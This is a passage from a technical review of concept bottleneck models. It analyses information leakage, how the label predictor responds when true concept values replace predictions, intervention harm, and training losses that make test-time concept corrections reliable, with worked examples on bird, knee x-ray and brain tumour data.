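Leakage is the information that the predicted concepts add about the answer beyond what all the true concept labels provide. To estimate it, one classifier is trained on the true labels alone and another on the true labels plus the predicted values. The estimate is the first classifier's average log loss minus the second's. On artificial data with known amounts of leakage, the estimate usually rose and fell with the true amount. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, gave the most reliable results. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for a real amount of information, so a small positive value may also be noise.

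The measure of Makonnen and colleagues can be zero when the task score of Parisini and colleagues is positive. Suppose the "black wing" value also reveals the bill colour, which is another named concept. The task score is positive because the value carries more information about the species than the "black wing" label does. The measure of Makonnen and colleagues is zero because the true labels already include the bill colour. Overwriting "black wing" would still remove information about the bill colour, so a zero on their measure doesn't make a single group's influence safe to interpret.

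A model can predict concepts perfectly and still leak information through them. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on 3dshapes, a set of artificial images, with different weights on the concept labels. Both models had concept and answer accuracies of 1.000. Replacing all the predicted concepts with labels left the first model's accuracy unchanged but lowered the second's by 67 percentage points. The true concepts determine the answer in this dataset, but the second model's label predictor had learned to rely on finer differences in the predicted values, which the replacement removed.

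Across eight test settings, the correlation between their task score and the accuracy lost in this way ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. They rightly say that good performance after substitution doesn't rule out leakage, but they also treat poor performance as certain evidence of it. That is too strong for partial substitution, because in the earlier example with cancelling errors, correcting one concept group raised the error of a model that used only hard values.

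### Removing leakage

Almudévar and colleagues attribute leakage to a missing penalty in the training objective. The concept loss rewards a score for containing its concept but does not penalise it for containing anything else, so a score could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective. They add a term that pulls each score towards a fixed target, which minimises $I(\hat{c}_j; X \mid c_j)$, the information the score carries about the image once the concept is known.

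To test this, they left some properties of the images out of the concept set and measured how much the model's representation reduced uncertainty about those properties, beyond what the true concepts did.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary model | Leakage, strongest penalty | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
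| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

On the two artificial datasets, the penalty removed all of the leakage, and accuracy fell sharply because the named concepts contain little information about the answer. Almudévar and colleagues regard this as an honest result, since the ordinary models relied on unnamed information for their accuracy. On photographs, the penalty removed little of the leakage.

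The Shapes3D results also show how a leakage measure can mislead. With the weakest penalty, the model leaked only 2.5% about the withheld colours but still predicted the shape correctly every time, which is impossible from the true concepts alone. The measure missed this leak about the shape because it covered only the colours.

In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) penalise $I(X;C)$, all the information the concepts take from the image, while rewarding information about the answer. This penalty is less selective, because it also applies to information the concepts should carry, such as a correctly predicted wing colour. Accuracy improved in most of their comparisons. In a jointly trained model with soft concept values on the bird data, it rose from 70.8% to 72.7%, and a leakage score called the Oracle Impurity Score fell from 4.69 to 2.01.

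The score is weak evidence that leakage fell. It measures how well each concept's value predicts the other concepts' labels, so it doesn't cover leakage about the answer. Parisini and colleagues found that it is well above zero even for independently trained models with hard values, which should have no leakage. Similarly, Galliamov and colleagues' hard, independent model scores 3.77, worse than their soft model with the new penalty. They also report that ordinary concept bottleneck models sometimes keep less information about the image than the penalised ones, although the penalty should reduce that information.

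### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks eliminating leakage is the wrong goal. Labels are expensive, and nobody can list every concept a future task will need. Models built on concept lists generated by language models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. If the concepts are incomplete, a model without leakage can't use the rest of the image, so it has to be less accurate. Its explanation is no fuller either, because the named concepts don't determine the answer with or without leakage. Experts also explain their judgements only partially, and a partial explanation is more useful from an accurate model than from an inaccurate one.

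He also objects that critics rarely define the interpretability that leakage is supposed to destroy, which makes their claim impossible to test. Some leaky models do well on the usual measures. Concept embedding models, for example, leak heavily and still improve when someone corrects their concepts.

What matters, in his view, is where the extra information is. He divides each concept's representation into a part $\bar{C}_i$, which an intervention changes, and a remainder $R_i$, which it leaves alone. With $R$ for all the remainders together and $C_{-i}$ for all concepts except the $i$-th, leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

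$$\text{Sufficiency:}\quad I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

$$\text{Localisation:}\quad I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

Sufficiency means that the remainders contain all the information about the answer that the true concepts lack. Localisation means that the editable part of a concept adds as much information about the answer to the rest of the representation as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

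He tested the idea on the bird dataset using only 22 concepts, from seven of the 28 concept groups. He compared a standard independently trained bottleneck with a leaky model, which had a residual path of 500 unlabelled units and a training loss that also penalised wrong answers after full substitution. The standard model classified 47.6% of the birds correctly and the leaky one 73.3%, although their concept predictions were almost equally good (AUROC 0.939 and 0.937). Substitution improved the leaky model further, and after several corrections it was more accurate than the standard model was with all 22 concepts correct.

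He then compared the two linear label predictors by listing, for each species, the five inputs with the largest weights. The two models' lists shared 4.31 inputs on average, although the leaky model had 522 inputs in total. Two standard models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45. Without the special loss, the leaky model shared only 2.01 with the standard one. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the leaky model shouldn't count as interpretable if the standard one does.

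His experiments also include the kind of deletion described in the crow example. On animal photographs, using only nine of the 85 attributes, jointly trained models whose only leakage was in the concept values beat the standard model at first, but their accuracy dropped when true labels replaced those values.

### What the defence establishes for diagnosis

The bird experiment is good evidence that a leaky model can be both accurate and correctable, which is what a radiologist needs from a working tool. The defence does not establish whether a group's influence measures how much harm that group's errors do.

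Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network, chose 22 units in a late layer and trained the network to answer correctly when true concept labels overwrote those units. The training didn't require the units to predict the concepts before the edit, yet substituting the labels still improved the network's answers substantially. In such a network, a label may supply information that the unit never represented, so a fall in error doesn't show that a mistaken concept caused the original error.

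The weight comparison is also limited because it covers only the five largest weights, and 500 small ones can together matter more. The small weights probably matter a lot here, since the leaky model was 26 points more accurate than the standard one. The comparison also can't show whether the path carries a second copy of the wing colour.

If localisation held exactly, the path couldn't hold a full copy of the wing value, because the value would add nothing to a path that already contained it. But Espinosa Zarlenga infers localisation from the bird model's behaviour rather than measuring it, and he notes that the quantities involved are probably intractable in large representations.

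Even a model that meets both conditions can mix a concept with other information. Consider four equally common species that differ in wing colour, which the model names, and bill shape, which it doesn't:

| | Hooked bill | Straight bill |
|---|---|---|
| **Black wing** | Path outputs 1 | Path outputs 0 |
| **Brown wing** | Path outputs 0 | Path outputs 1 |

Given the true wing colour, the path's output determines the bill, so sufficiency holds. On its own, the output says nothing about the wing, so the wing value still adds its full share of information, and localisation holds as closely as the encoder is accurate. Now suppose the encoder misreads the black wing of a bird with a hooked bill. The label predictor combines "brown" with the path's 1, infers a straight bill and gets both properties wrong. If the loss counts the properties on which the chosen species differs from the true one,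 correcting the wing lowers it by 2. If the path had recorded the bill directly, the same correction would lower it by only 1. Both versions meet the conditions and improve when corrected, but in the first, the influence of wing colour includes errors about the bill. (Verghese and colleagues prove that the two conditions don't rule out intervention harm either.)

Concept embeddings can raise influence in another way. When training sometimes replaces predictions with true labels, the network can learn to put more information about the answer into whichever of a concept's two vectors the true label will select. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage. They found it in embedding models trained on the birds and on one artificial dataset, but not in those trained on three other datasets. In the models with leakage, a true label both corrects the concept and gives $f$ a more informative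 vector, so the error can fall by more than the concept mistake had added.

### Checks to run before interpreting an influence

An experimenter can run all of these checks on a model with labelled concepts, using separate data for training and testing.

1. **Are the concepts complete?** Train several label predictors on the true labels alone, from linear to very flexible, and compare them with an unrestricted network. If even the flexible ones do much worse, the concepts are incomplete. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage with incomplete concepts in 14 of 15 comparisons. If only the linear one does badly, $f$ is too simple, which increased leakage in seven of nine. The check is uninformative on the standard bird labels, which give each species its own profile and so look complete automatically.

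2. **Does $f$ depend on exact values?** Train one label predictor on soft values and another on rounded ones. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial data whose concepts reveal nothing about the answer. Soft values gave high accuracy there, and hard values brought it down to about 50%, the level of guessing. On real data, a gap can also have an innocent cause, because a probability of 0.6 conveys honest doubt about the wing.

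3. **Do the predictions add anything to the labels?** The two-classifier comparison of Makonnen and colleagues removes that ambiguity, since doubt about a concept is worthless to someone who knows its true value. To see how large an estimate noise can produce, repeat the comparison after shuffling the predicted values among cases with identical concept labels.

4. **Does one concept do the work of many?** Retrain the model with a single concept, as Margeloiu and colleagues did, and compare it with a predictor that receives only that concept's true label. A much lower error means that this kind of training produces leakage. To examine the original model without retraining it, compute the task score for each concept.

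5. **Does the residual path contain the concept?** Train a probe to predict the concept from $r(x)$. If it succeeds, find out whether $f$ uses that information. On the knee x-rays, for example, take two knees with the same grade and the same findings except for one bone spur. Write in all the true labels for the first knee, then give it the second knee's $r(x)$. If the predicted grade consistently shifts across many such pairs in the direction of the second knee's spur rating, the path probably still carries evidence about the spur after the correction, and the spur's influence is too low.

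## Whether the label predictor responds correctly to true concept values

The drop in error after oracle substitution shows how much error the concept mistakes caused only if the label predictor $f$ responds correctly to true concept values. It can respond incorrectly even when every concept carries only the information it names. Sequential and joint training fit $f$ to the encoder's predictions, so true labels may be unlike the inputs it was trained on.

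### How true values differ from predicted ones

Suppose a knee model has a single concept, joint narrowing, and the true grade always equals the true narrowing rating. During joint training with a small concept weight, the encoder learns to output half the true rating, and $f$ learns to double its input. For a knee with a rating of 1, the encoder outputs 0.5 and $f$ returns the right grade, 1. If we replace the 0.5 with the true rating, $f$ returns 2, so correcting the concept error makes a correct grade wrong.

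The label predictor can also respond too weakly. Suppose severe disease occurs exactly when a bone spur is present, half of all knees have a spur, and an encoder with hard values is right 75% of the time. With sequential training, $f$ learns to predict a 75% chance of severe disease when the encoder outputs "present" and a 25% chance when it outputs "absent". It returns the same probabilities after we substitute the true labels, although each label now determines whether the disease is severe. The average squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.0625, while an $f$ that relied fully on the labels would reach zero. The measured influence is therefore only two-thirds of the error reduction that the labels make possible.

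*TRACE* (Tarek, Saber and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a model for judging how brain tumours respond to treatment, says that concept bottleneck models have a known failure. The label predictor adapts to the encoder's systematic errors, so correct concept values fall outside the data it learned from.

Partial substitution produces even less familiar inputs, because it mixes labels with predictions. The bird dataset has 28 concept groups, so there are $2^{28}$ (about 268 million) ways to choose which groups to replace. Independent training covers only the case where every group is replaced with its true label, while sequential and joint training cover only the case where none is. If the encoder predicts a sparrow's concepts for a crow and we correct only the wings, $f$ receives the concepts of a black-winged sparrow, which may match no species in the dataset. Verghese and colleagues point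 out that this can happen even when the concepts are complete.

When Galliamov and colleagues corrected concept groups in random order, the accuracy of jointly trained models with soft values dipped sharply midway through the sequence. They attribute the dip to leakage, and their penalised models, which leak less on their measure, improved steadily. But replacing more groups should also remove more of the leaked information, so the timing of the dip suggests that unfamiliar mixtures of predicted and true values also contribute to it.

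### Failed substitutions on the knee x-rays

As a control in their 2020 experiments, Koh and colleagues jointly trained the concept and label predictors of a knee model with a concept weight of 0.01, a hundredth of the weight in their main model. The control's concept values matched the true findings less closely, and replacing them with labels slightly increased the error in the predicted grade. Leakage or a mismatch of scale, like the one in the doubling example, could cause this.

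Koh and colleagues also found that the independent model had a slightly higher error than the sequential and joint models before any substitution, but a lower error once all ten findings had their true values. They attribute both results to the values that $f$ learned from. The independent model's $f$ learned from true labels, so predicted values are unfamiliar input, whereas $f$ in the other two models learned from predicted values, so true values are unfamiliar.

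When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer label predictor with a linear one, the models were about as accurate as before, but substitution helped them less. They couldn't say why, but they note that the independent model rules out the shift in inputs as a full explanation, because its $f$ is trained on true labels and also receives true labels during substitution. After full substitution, that model's remaining error is the error of a linear function of the true findings. The grade may depend on combinations of findings that a linear function can't represent, and the encoder's mistakes may mask this error until true labels replace its predictions. If so, the linear model's smaller gain from substitution reflects a limitation of $f$ and doesn't mean that the concept errors were less serious.

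Koh and colleagues conclude that good accuracy on both the task and the concepts isn't enough to predict how a model will respond to correction.

### Intervention harm

Verghese and colleagues turn these failures into a quantity. The intervention harm of correcting a set of concepts $S$ is

$$\eta(S) = R(S) - R(\text{none})$$

where $R$ is the average task error, as before. The correction is harmful if $\eta(S)$ is above zero. For a single group, this is the influence of the group alone with the opposite sign, so an influence of −3 is a harm of 3. They speak of endpoint harm when $S$ contains every named concept and of partial harm when it contains only some.

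Someone who corrects concepts one at a time follows a path through these sets. Verghese and colleagues call a path harmful if the error at any intermediate point is higher than it was before the first correction. A step can raise the error without making the path harmful, as long as earlier steps lowered it by more.

Correcting concepts can make predictions worse even when $f$ is not faulty. In the earlier example with cancelling errors, correcting B alone raised the number of wrong diagnoses from 20 to 23, while correcting both groups lowered it to 2. One of the two possible correction orders therefore increases errors at first, although $f$ applies the same sensible rule throughout.

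In the tumour model of Tarek and colleagues, correcting one concept can make a correct prediction wrong. The encoder estimates a tumour's volume on two scans, and a fixed formula computes the percentage change. Growth of 40% or more indicates progressive disease. Suppose the tumour measures 10 cm³ on both scans and the encoder estimates 5 cm³ both times. The computed change is zero, which is right. If a doctor then corrects only the second volume, the computed growth is 100%, a false alarm caused by the uncorrected first volume rather than by the formula.

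Replacing every predicted concept with its label is a better test of $f$ because no concept errors remain to cancel one another. If the error still rises, either $f$ handles true values badly, the edit erased information that $f$ was using, or the labels are wrong. The replaced values may still have been meaningful. Shi and colleagues make this point about binary replacement, which badly damaged their model, while a gentler edit with the same labels improved it.

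### A correction that moves an error

A theorem by Verghese and colleagues shows that harm can occur even when $f$ is as good as it can be for the inputs it normally receives. The theorem concerns sufficiency and localisation, the two conditions supposed to make leakage benign. Their construction resembles the earlier example of four species that differ in wing colour, which is one of the model's concepts, and bill shape, which isn't. Here, though, the residual path records bill shape relative to the predicted wing colour instead of the true one.

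1. Let the true wing colour $C$ and the bill shape $U$ be independent coin flips, each 0 or 1.
2. The encoder outputs a wing colour $\hat{C}$, which is wrong with probability $p$.
3. The residual path outputs $Z = 0$ if $\hat{C}$ and $U$ are equal and $Z = 1$ if they differ.
4. The answer is the number $Y = C + bU$, where $b$ is greater than 1, so that a mistake about the bill costs more than a mistake about the wing.
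5. The label predictor compares the wing value it receives with $Z$ to infer the bill, then adds up the two parts. In symbols, $f(c, z) = c + b\,(c \oplus z)$, where $c \oplus z$ is 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are the same.

Before any correction, $f$ infers the bill correctly every time, because the path used the same predicted wing colour that $f$ receives. Its only mistakes are about the wing. Correcting the wing breaks the match between the two inputs, and $f$ then infers the wrong bill. Here is a misread bird with $C = 1$, $U = 1$ and $b = 3$:

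| | Wing value | Path output | Inferred bill | Model's answer | True answer | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| After correction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

Every misread bird goes from a squared error of 1 to one of $b^2$, and the other birds don't change. The average error therefore rises from $p$ to $b^2 p$, and the harm is

$$\eta = (b^2 - 1)\,p$$

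With $p = 0.1$ and $b = 3$, the error rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

This $f$ is the best possible predictor for uncorrected inputs, with its output rounded to the nearest value that $Y$ can take. Retraining it for corrected inputs wouldn't help much unless the path also changed. The path still encodes the bill relative to a wing colour that the correction has replaced, so even the best predictor for corrected inputs would have an average error of $b^2 p(1-p) = 0.81$.

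Localisation holds exactly in this construction, since the path's output alone gives no information about the wing. Sufficiency holds only approximately, because the true wing colour and the path together do not fully determine the bill. At $p = 0.1$, they fall almost half a bit short of the one bit needed to identify it. This gap shrinks towards zero as the encoder improves, and Verghese and colleagues can still make the harm as large as they like by choosing a large enough $b$.

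A larger $b$ also increases the variance of the answers. The harm is always less than $4p$ times this variance, so it is negligible relative to this variance when the encoder is accurate. If we count wrong answers instead of squaring the errors, the correction does no harm, because the share of wrong answers is $p$ both before and after. The theorem shows that the two conditions don't guarantee safe corrections, but experiments are needed to measure how much harm occurs in practice.

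### Training a model for substitution

Researchers have tried to prevent such failures by including true concept values in the inputs to $f$ during training. The simplest method, used in the RandInt procedure for concept embedding models, replaces randomly chosen concept predictions with their labels. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compare it to dropout, which switches off random units so that a network can't depend on any one of them. In effect, training averages over a huge family of models, each with labels for a different set of concepts.

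Random substitution covers the mixed inputs unevenly. With 112 concepts and a probability of 0.25, an average of 28 concepts receive their labels, and more than about 42 rarely do. The model therefore trains mostly on lightly corrected inputs and almost never on fully corrected ones. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a variant that sets the number of corrected concepts directly. For each training example, the variant draws several random sets of that size, computes the loss after correcting each set, and averages the losses.

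In the paper that introduced IntCEM, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues criticise RandInt on two other grounds. It penalises a wrong answer equally however many labels the model has received, so training does not particularly encourage the model to make good use of additional ones. It also assumes that people will correct concepts at random. IntCEM addresses the first problem by penalising wrong answers more heavily after corrections, and the second by learning a policy for choosing which concepts to correct. The gain from RandInt also depends on the model. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) found that it helped MixCEM less than the original embedding model, probably because MixCEM's own training loss already favours models that respond to corrections.

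Tarek and colleagues combine random substitution with a penalty for inconsistency:

1. Run the model normally and store its answer.
2. Replace each predicted tumour measurement with its true value, with a probability that rises from 0.3 to 0.8 over the first 15 passes through the data.
3. Recompute the percentage changes and threshold flags, and run $f$ again.
4. Penalise the difference between the two answers.

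The comparison with and without the penalty covers only one of five test splits, the one on which the model did best. Its macro F1 score, an average over the four response categories, was 0.696 with the penalty and 0.354 without it. Even with the penalty, correcting more than two concepts in random order left the model less accurate than correcting none. Tarek and colleagues attribute this to inconsistencies between corrected and uncorrected measurements, as in the example with the two volumes.

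The penalty can also complicate measurements of influence by making a concept's influence too small. A model can satisfy the penalty by giving the same answer before and after a correction, even if the first answer was wrong.

Espinosa Zarlenga uses a full-substitution loss. For each training example, the procedure replaces all the predicted concepts with their true labels, keeps the residual path, runs $f$ a second time, and adds the resulting task error to the training loss. This added term is $R(\text{all})$ on the training data, and it lengthened the training of a concept embedding model by about 10%. If this term outweighs all the others, the result is independent training.

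A short derivation shows what this does to the residual path. If $f$ is flexible enough and the loss is cross-entropy, the lowest loss it can reach is the uncertainty about the answer given the true concepts $C$ and the path's output $R$:

$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C)$$

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by increasing the second term, the information about the answer that the path adds to the true concepts. With a strong weight on this loss, several leaky models that had gained little or nothing from correct labels began to benefit from them. But the loss applies only after every concept has its label, and it does not directly constrain how the model behaves when only some concepts have labels.

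Verghese and colleagues add a monotonic loss for the partial corrections:

1. Choose at random how many concepts already have their true labels, with every number equally likely.
2. Shuffle the concepts, put that many of them in $S$, and call the next one $i$.
3. Compute the task loss with the labels for $S$, written $\ell_S$, and then with the label for $i$ as well, written $\ell_{S \cup \{i\}}$.
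4. If the extra label raised the loss, add the increase to the training loss. If it didn't, add nothing.

In symbols, the penalty is

$$\max\big(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S\big)$$

A model could also lower this penalty by distorting its concept predictions, so the penalty adjusts only $f$ and the residual path. In the artificial experiments, leaving out this safeguard made the concept predictions clearly worse.

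The penalty has two weaknesses. It is zero for a model that ignores its concepts, since no correction can then change the answer. It also applies to each example separately, so it penalizes a sound $f$ for the temporary harm of correcting only some of the errors that cancel each other. In the example with groups A and B, the half-corrected patients look exactly like patients who really have both findings. Without a residual path, $f$ could avoid the penalty on the half-corrected patients only by risking mistakes on the patients who really have both.

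### What the two losses achieved

Verghese and colleagues tested both losses on artificial data with five named concepts and between two and fifteen unnamed ones. The input was a noisy mixture of all the concepts, and each model had a residual path of five units. They trained 10,500 models, varying the strength of each loss and how much the answer depended on the unnamed concepts. They tested each model on all 32 possible sets of corrections to the named concepts and all 120 orders of making them.

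Without either loss, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. Endpoint harm and the share of harmful orders both rose as the answer depended more on unnamed concepts, while the largest partial harm stayed about the same. The full-substitution loss made endpoint harm negative, so complete correction helped on average, but partial harm remained. Adding the monotonic loss cut the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. On its own, the monotonic loss reduced endpoint harm less than the full-substitution loss did. Moderate weights on the two losses changed task accuracy by at most 0.043 percentage points.

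For the bird images, they built 80 sets of 50 attributes that differed in how much they revealed about the species. They trained three models on each set: one without the extra losses, one with the full-substitution loss and one with both losses. Each model had a residual path of 32 units. They followed the same 512 random orders in every model and measured the error by log loss, which is high when the model gives the right species a low probability.

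The full-substitution loss lowered average endpoint harm from 0.0198 to −0.0019, but 91.2% of the sampled orders still passed through a harmful state, and the largest partial harm averaged 0.0054. Adding the monotonic loss reduced these figures to 51.4% and 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed close to 78% in all three versions.

These harms are small. A log-loss increase of 0.0198 means that the typical probability of the right species falls by about 2%, such as from 50% to 49%. Increases of 0.0054 and 0.0004 correspond to falls of about 0.5% and 0.04%. The percentages of harmful orders look more alarming because an order counts as harmful if the loss at any of its 49 intermediate states exceeds the starting loss by more than 0.00000001. Random variation in the 2,374 test images could easily push the loss over that threshold. The drop in the size of the harm is therefore better evidence that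 the monotonic loss helps than the drop in harmful orders from 91.2% to 51.4%.

With the full-substitution loss, replacing all 50 predicted attributes with their correct labels improved the log loss by only 0.0019. Either the encoder's mistakes about these attributes barely matter, or $f$ barely uses the attributes and relies on the residual path.

Substituting wrong values helps to distinguish these explanations, because a model that ignores its concepts will ignore wrong values too. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) applies this test to the bird data. The paper's model, LDCBM, gained more from correct values than a concept embedding model did and lost more from a full set of wrong ones, which suggests that LDCBM's answers depend more on the named concepts. The test can't show whether a response is the right size, because the $f$ that doubled every narrowing rating would respond strongly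 to both correct and wrong values.

People also do not choose concepts in random order when they use such models. Verghese and colleagues acknowledge that a user or a query policy may choose concepts in an order that training rarely covered, and that some of the mixed inputs may be too implausible to be worth training on.

### Whether this training inflates influence

If training rewards a model for doing well after substitution, a large influence may reflect the training more than the seriousness of the concept errors. Two models with the same encoder make the same concept mistakes, but correcting the spur might lower the first model's error from 20% to 14% and the second's from 24% to 10%. The spur's influence is then 6 points in the first model and 14 in the second, because the second does better with the label and worse without it. A comparison between models should therefore include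 the error before and after substitution as well as the difference.

The ordinary network that Espinosa Zarlenga trained to use labels written into 22 of its units is an extreme case. Without those labels, the units ranked images by the corresponding concepts with an average AUROC of 0.81, which he takes as a sign that the network had learned to keep each concept in its own unit. But his standard bottleneck model reached 0.94, and the units' values were never meant to be predictions, so the gain from labels is weak evidence that the units represented the concepts incorrectly.

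The influence still correctly measures how much the tested model's error falls when someone supplies the labels, which is what a radiologist needs to know when deciding which finding to check. It can't be applied to a model trained differently, even one with the same encoder.

Training $f$ without substitution doesn't give a neutral score either. In the example with the 75% accurate encoder, the influence was too small because $f$ had learned to give little weight to the spur output. Every influence depends on both the encoder's mistakes and how the particular $f$ responds when they are corrected.

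An experimenter can partly separate the two by freezing the encoder and fitting more than one label predictor to it. The knee models of Koh and colleagues allow a rough version of this, since their independent and sequential models use the same kind of encoder and differ only in $f$. With no concepts corrected, their typical errors were 0.435 and 0.418 grades, respectively. Margeloiu and colleagues found an error of 0.16 grades for a predictor given all ten true findings, and we can use this as the independent model's error after full substitution. On these figures, full substitution lowers the independent model's squared error by about 0.164, and fitting $f$ to predicted values removes about 0.015 of that without any labels at test time. About a tenth of the apparent benefit of correct findings therefore came from $f$ not having been trained on predicted values, though this may be chance,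 because the error of independent models varies by about as much between training runs.

The same approach works for individual groups. With the encoder frozen, the experimenter fits one $f$ to predictions, one to labels and one to random mixtures of the two, then ranks the groups by influence under each. If bone spurs come first in all three rankings, the result doesn't depend on how $f$ learned to treat a true value. If they come first only for the $f$ fitted to labels, the experimenter should check how that $f$ handles the encoder's ordinary outputs before concluding that the spur predictions are the problem.

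## Whether one concept group can be changed while the others stay fixed

Replacing one concept group and leaving the rest as predicted can give the label predictor $f$ a combination of values that no real case could have. Suppose a model compares two brain scans using three concepts: the tumour's volume in January, its volume in June, and the percentage change between them. The encoder outputs 10 cm³, 12 cm³ and 20%. The true June volume is 15 cm³, so the experimenter corrects it. The label predictor now receives a percentage change of 20% alongside volumes that give a change of 50%.

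Tarek and colleagues warn that treating such measurements as independent concepts creates inconsistent states like this one and makes test-time corrections less reliable. Replacing whole concept groups prevents the simplest contradictions, such as a wing with two colours, but not contradictions between groups. The influence of a single group is therefore hard to interpret unless we know what should happen to the concepts that depend on it.

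### Direct and total effects

In causal inference, the total effect of one variable on another is the change in the second when someone sets the first from outside and everything else responds. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) defines the direct effect as the change when all other factors stay fixed.

For a concept group $G$, the direct effect on the error is the influence of $G$ alone, $R(\text{none}) - R(G)$. For the total effect, let $u_G$ be the concept values after $G$ has received its labels and the model has recomputed every concept that depends on $G$:

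$$\text{total effect of } G = R(\text{none}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y^{(i)},\, f(u_G^{(i)})\big)$$

To compare the two, suppose $f$ classifies the disease as progressive if the reported growth is at least 40% or the June volume is at least 30 cm³. The experimenter corrects the June volume for 100 patients. The last three columns show the number of wrong diagnoses.

| Patients | True volumes (cm³) | Predicted volumes (cm³) | Predicted change | No correction | June corrected, change left alone | June corrected, change recomputed |
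|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10, then 15 | 10, then 12 | 20% | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 28, then 42 | 28, then 28 | 0% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10, then 10 | 5, then 5 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 85 | Same as predicted | Same as true | Correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **100** | | | | **12** | **8** | **3** |

The direct effect of correcting the June volume is 12 − 8 = 4, and the total effect is 12 − 3 = 9. Recomputing the change fixes eight patients' predictions that were still wrong after correcting the volume alone, but it also creates three false alarms in patients whose January volume is still wrong.

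The recomputed change contributes more than the difference of 5. If we keep the wrong June volume and supply only the recomputed change, the errors also fall from 12 to 3, a gain of 9. The separate gains of 4 and 9 add up to more than the total effect because either input alone corrects the predictions for the four patients with large tumours.

Whether a developer needs the direct or the total effect depends on how the percentage change is produced. If the encoder predicts it separately, the encoder could get the June volume right and the change wrong, so the developer needs the direct effect. If a formula computes the change from the two volumes, a more accurate June volume also makes the change more accurate, so the developer needs the total effect.

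"Direct" and "indirect" can also describe effects of the input instead of the concept. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) relates concept edits to mediation analysis, which divides a treatment's effect among the intermediate steps that carry it. In that framework, changing one concept while holding the others at their observed values measures the input's indirect effect through that concept. In a strict bottleneck, the input has no direct effect because it can affect the prediction only through the concepts.

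### Passing on a correction through correlations

The percentage change follows from the volumes by arithmetic, but most concepts are only loosely related. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who sets a yellow warbler's main colour to yellow. An ordinary model keeps its old prediction for the crown, even though birds that are mostly yellow are more likely to have yellow crowns.

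Their model predicts a joint normal distribution over all the concept logits. Its mean $\mu$ contains the usual predictions, and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes which concepts tend to vary together. When someone sets the logits of the concepts in $S$ to new values $\eta'_S$, the average logits of the remaining concepts, written $\setminus S$, move to

$$\bar{\mu} = \mu_{\setminus S} + \Sigma_{\setminus S, S}\, \Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}\,(\eta'_S - \mu_S)$$

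Suppose the logits for a yellow main colour and a yellow crown each have a variance of 4 and their covariance is 3. The predicted logits are −1 for the main colour and −0.5 for the crown. Labelling the main colour as yellow raises its logit by 3, to 2, so the crown's logit rises by ¾ × 3 = 2.25, to 1.75. The predicted probability of a yellow crown therefore rises from 38% to 85%, which reverses the model's prediction even though nobody checked the crown.

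Here, when the percentile rule for replacing logits lowers a score that was already correct, the update also pushes related concepts the wrong way. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead search for a new logit that moves toward the label and stays within a 99% confidence region around the prediction. The label predictor receives the corrected concept as a plain 0 or 1.

Before any correction, the model classified 69.9% of the birds correctly, compared with 67.7% for an ordinary model with hard values and 69.6% for a concept embedding model. After a few corrections, it clearly outperformed both on the birds, small everyday photographs and artificial data.

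That is useful to someone correcting a model, but it makes influence harder to interpret. Suppose $f$ identifies species by crown colour and ignores the main colour. The encoder gets both colours wrong on ten birds with yellow bodies and yellow crowns. On three birds with yellow bodies and black crowns, it gets only the main colour wrong. Correcting the main colour makes the model change its crown prediction to yellow for nine of the ten birds and, wrongly, for all three with black crowns.

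| Correction | Wrong species, other concepts fixed | Wrong species, correlated concepts updated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Main colour | 10 | 4 |
| Crown | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The main colour's influence rises from 0 to 6, although $f$ never uses it. This is because the update makes its influence include the repairs to the crown, minus the damage to the three black crowns. The main colour's Shapley value rises from 0 to 3, while the crown's falls from 10 to 7.

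An encoder that recognised the main colour without being given the label would gain none of those six birds, because the model adjusts its other concept predictions, such as the crown's, only when someone supplies a label. A developer looking for faulty concepts should therefore measure each correction both with and without the update.

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) extends the method to the residual path, so that correcting a concept also changes the unnamed variables correlated with it. Otherwise, after someone corrects the bone spur concept, the residual path would still contain the old, wrong evidence about the spur. With this extension, however, the spur's influence includes changes to unnamed information as well as to other findings. Even full substitution changes more than the named concepts, because the model recomputes the residual variables from the corrected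 values.

### Passing on a correction with a trained updater

Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a small network $v$ to revise the other concepts after each correction. It takes the current mixture of labels and predictions, $\tilde{c}$, and outputs a new value for every concept. The model then restores the values that a person supplied:

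$$u_i = \begin{cases} \tilde{c}_i & \text{if } i \in S \\ v(\tilde{c})_i & \text{if } i \notin S \end{cases}$$

Developers train the updater by simulating a sequence of corrections and comparing its output with the true concepts after each step. They can add it to a finished model without changing the encoder or the label predictor.

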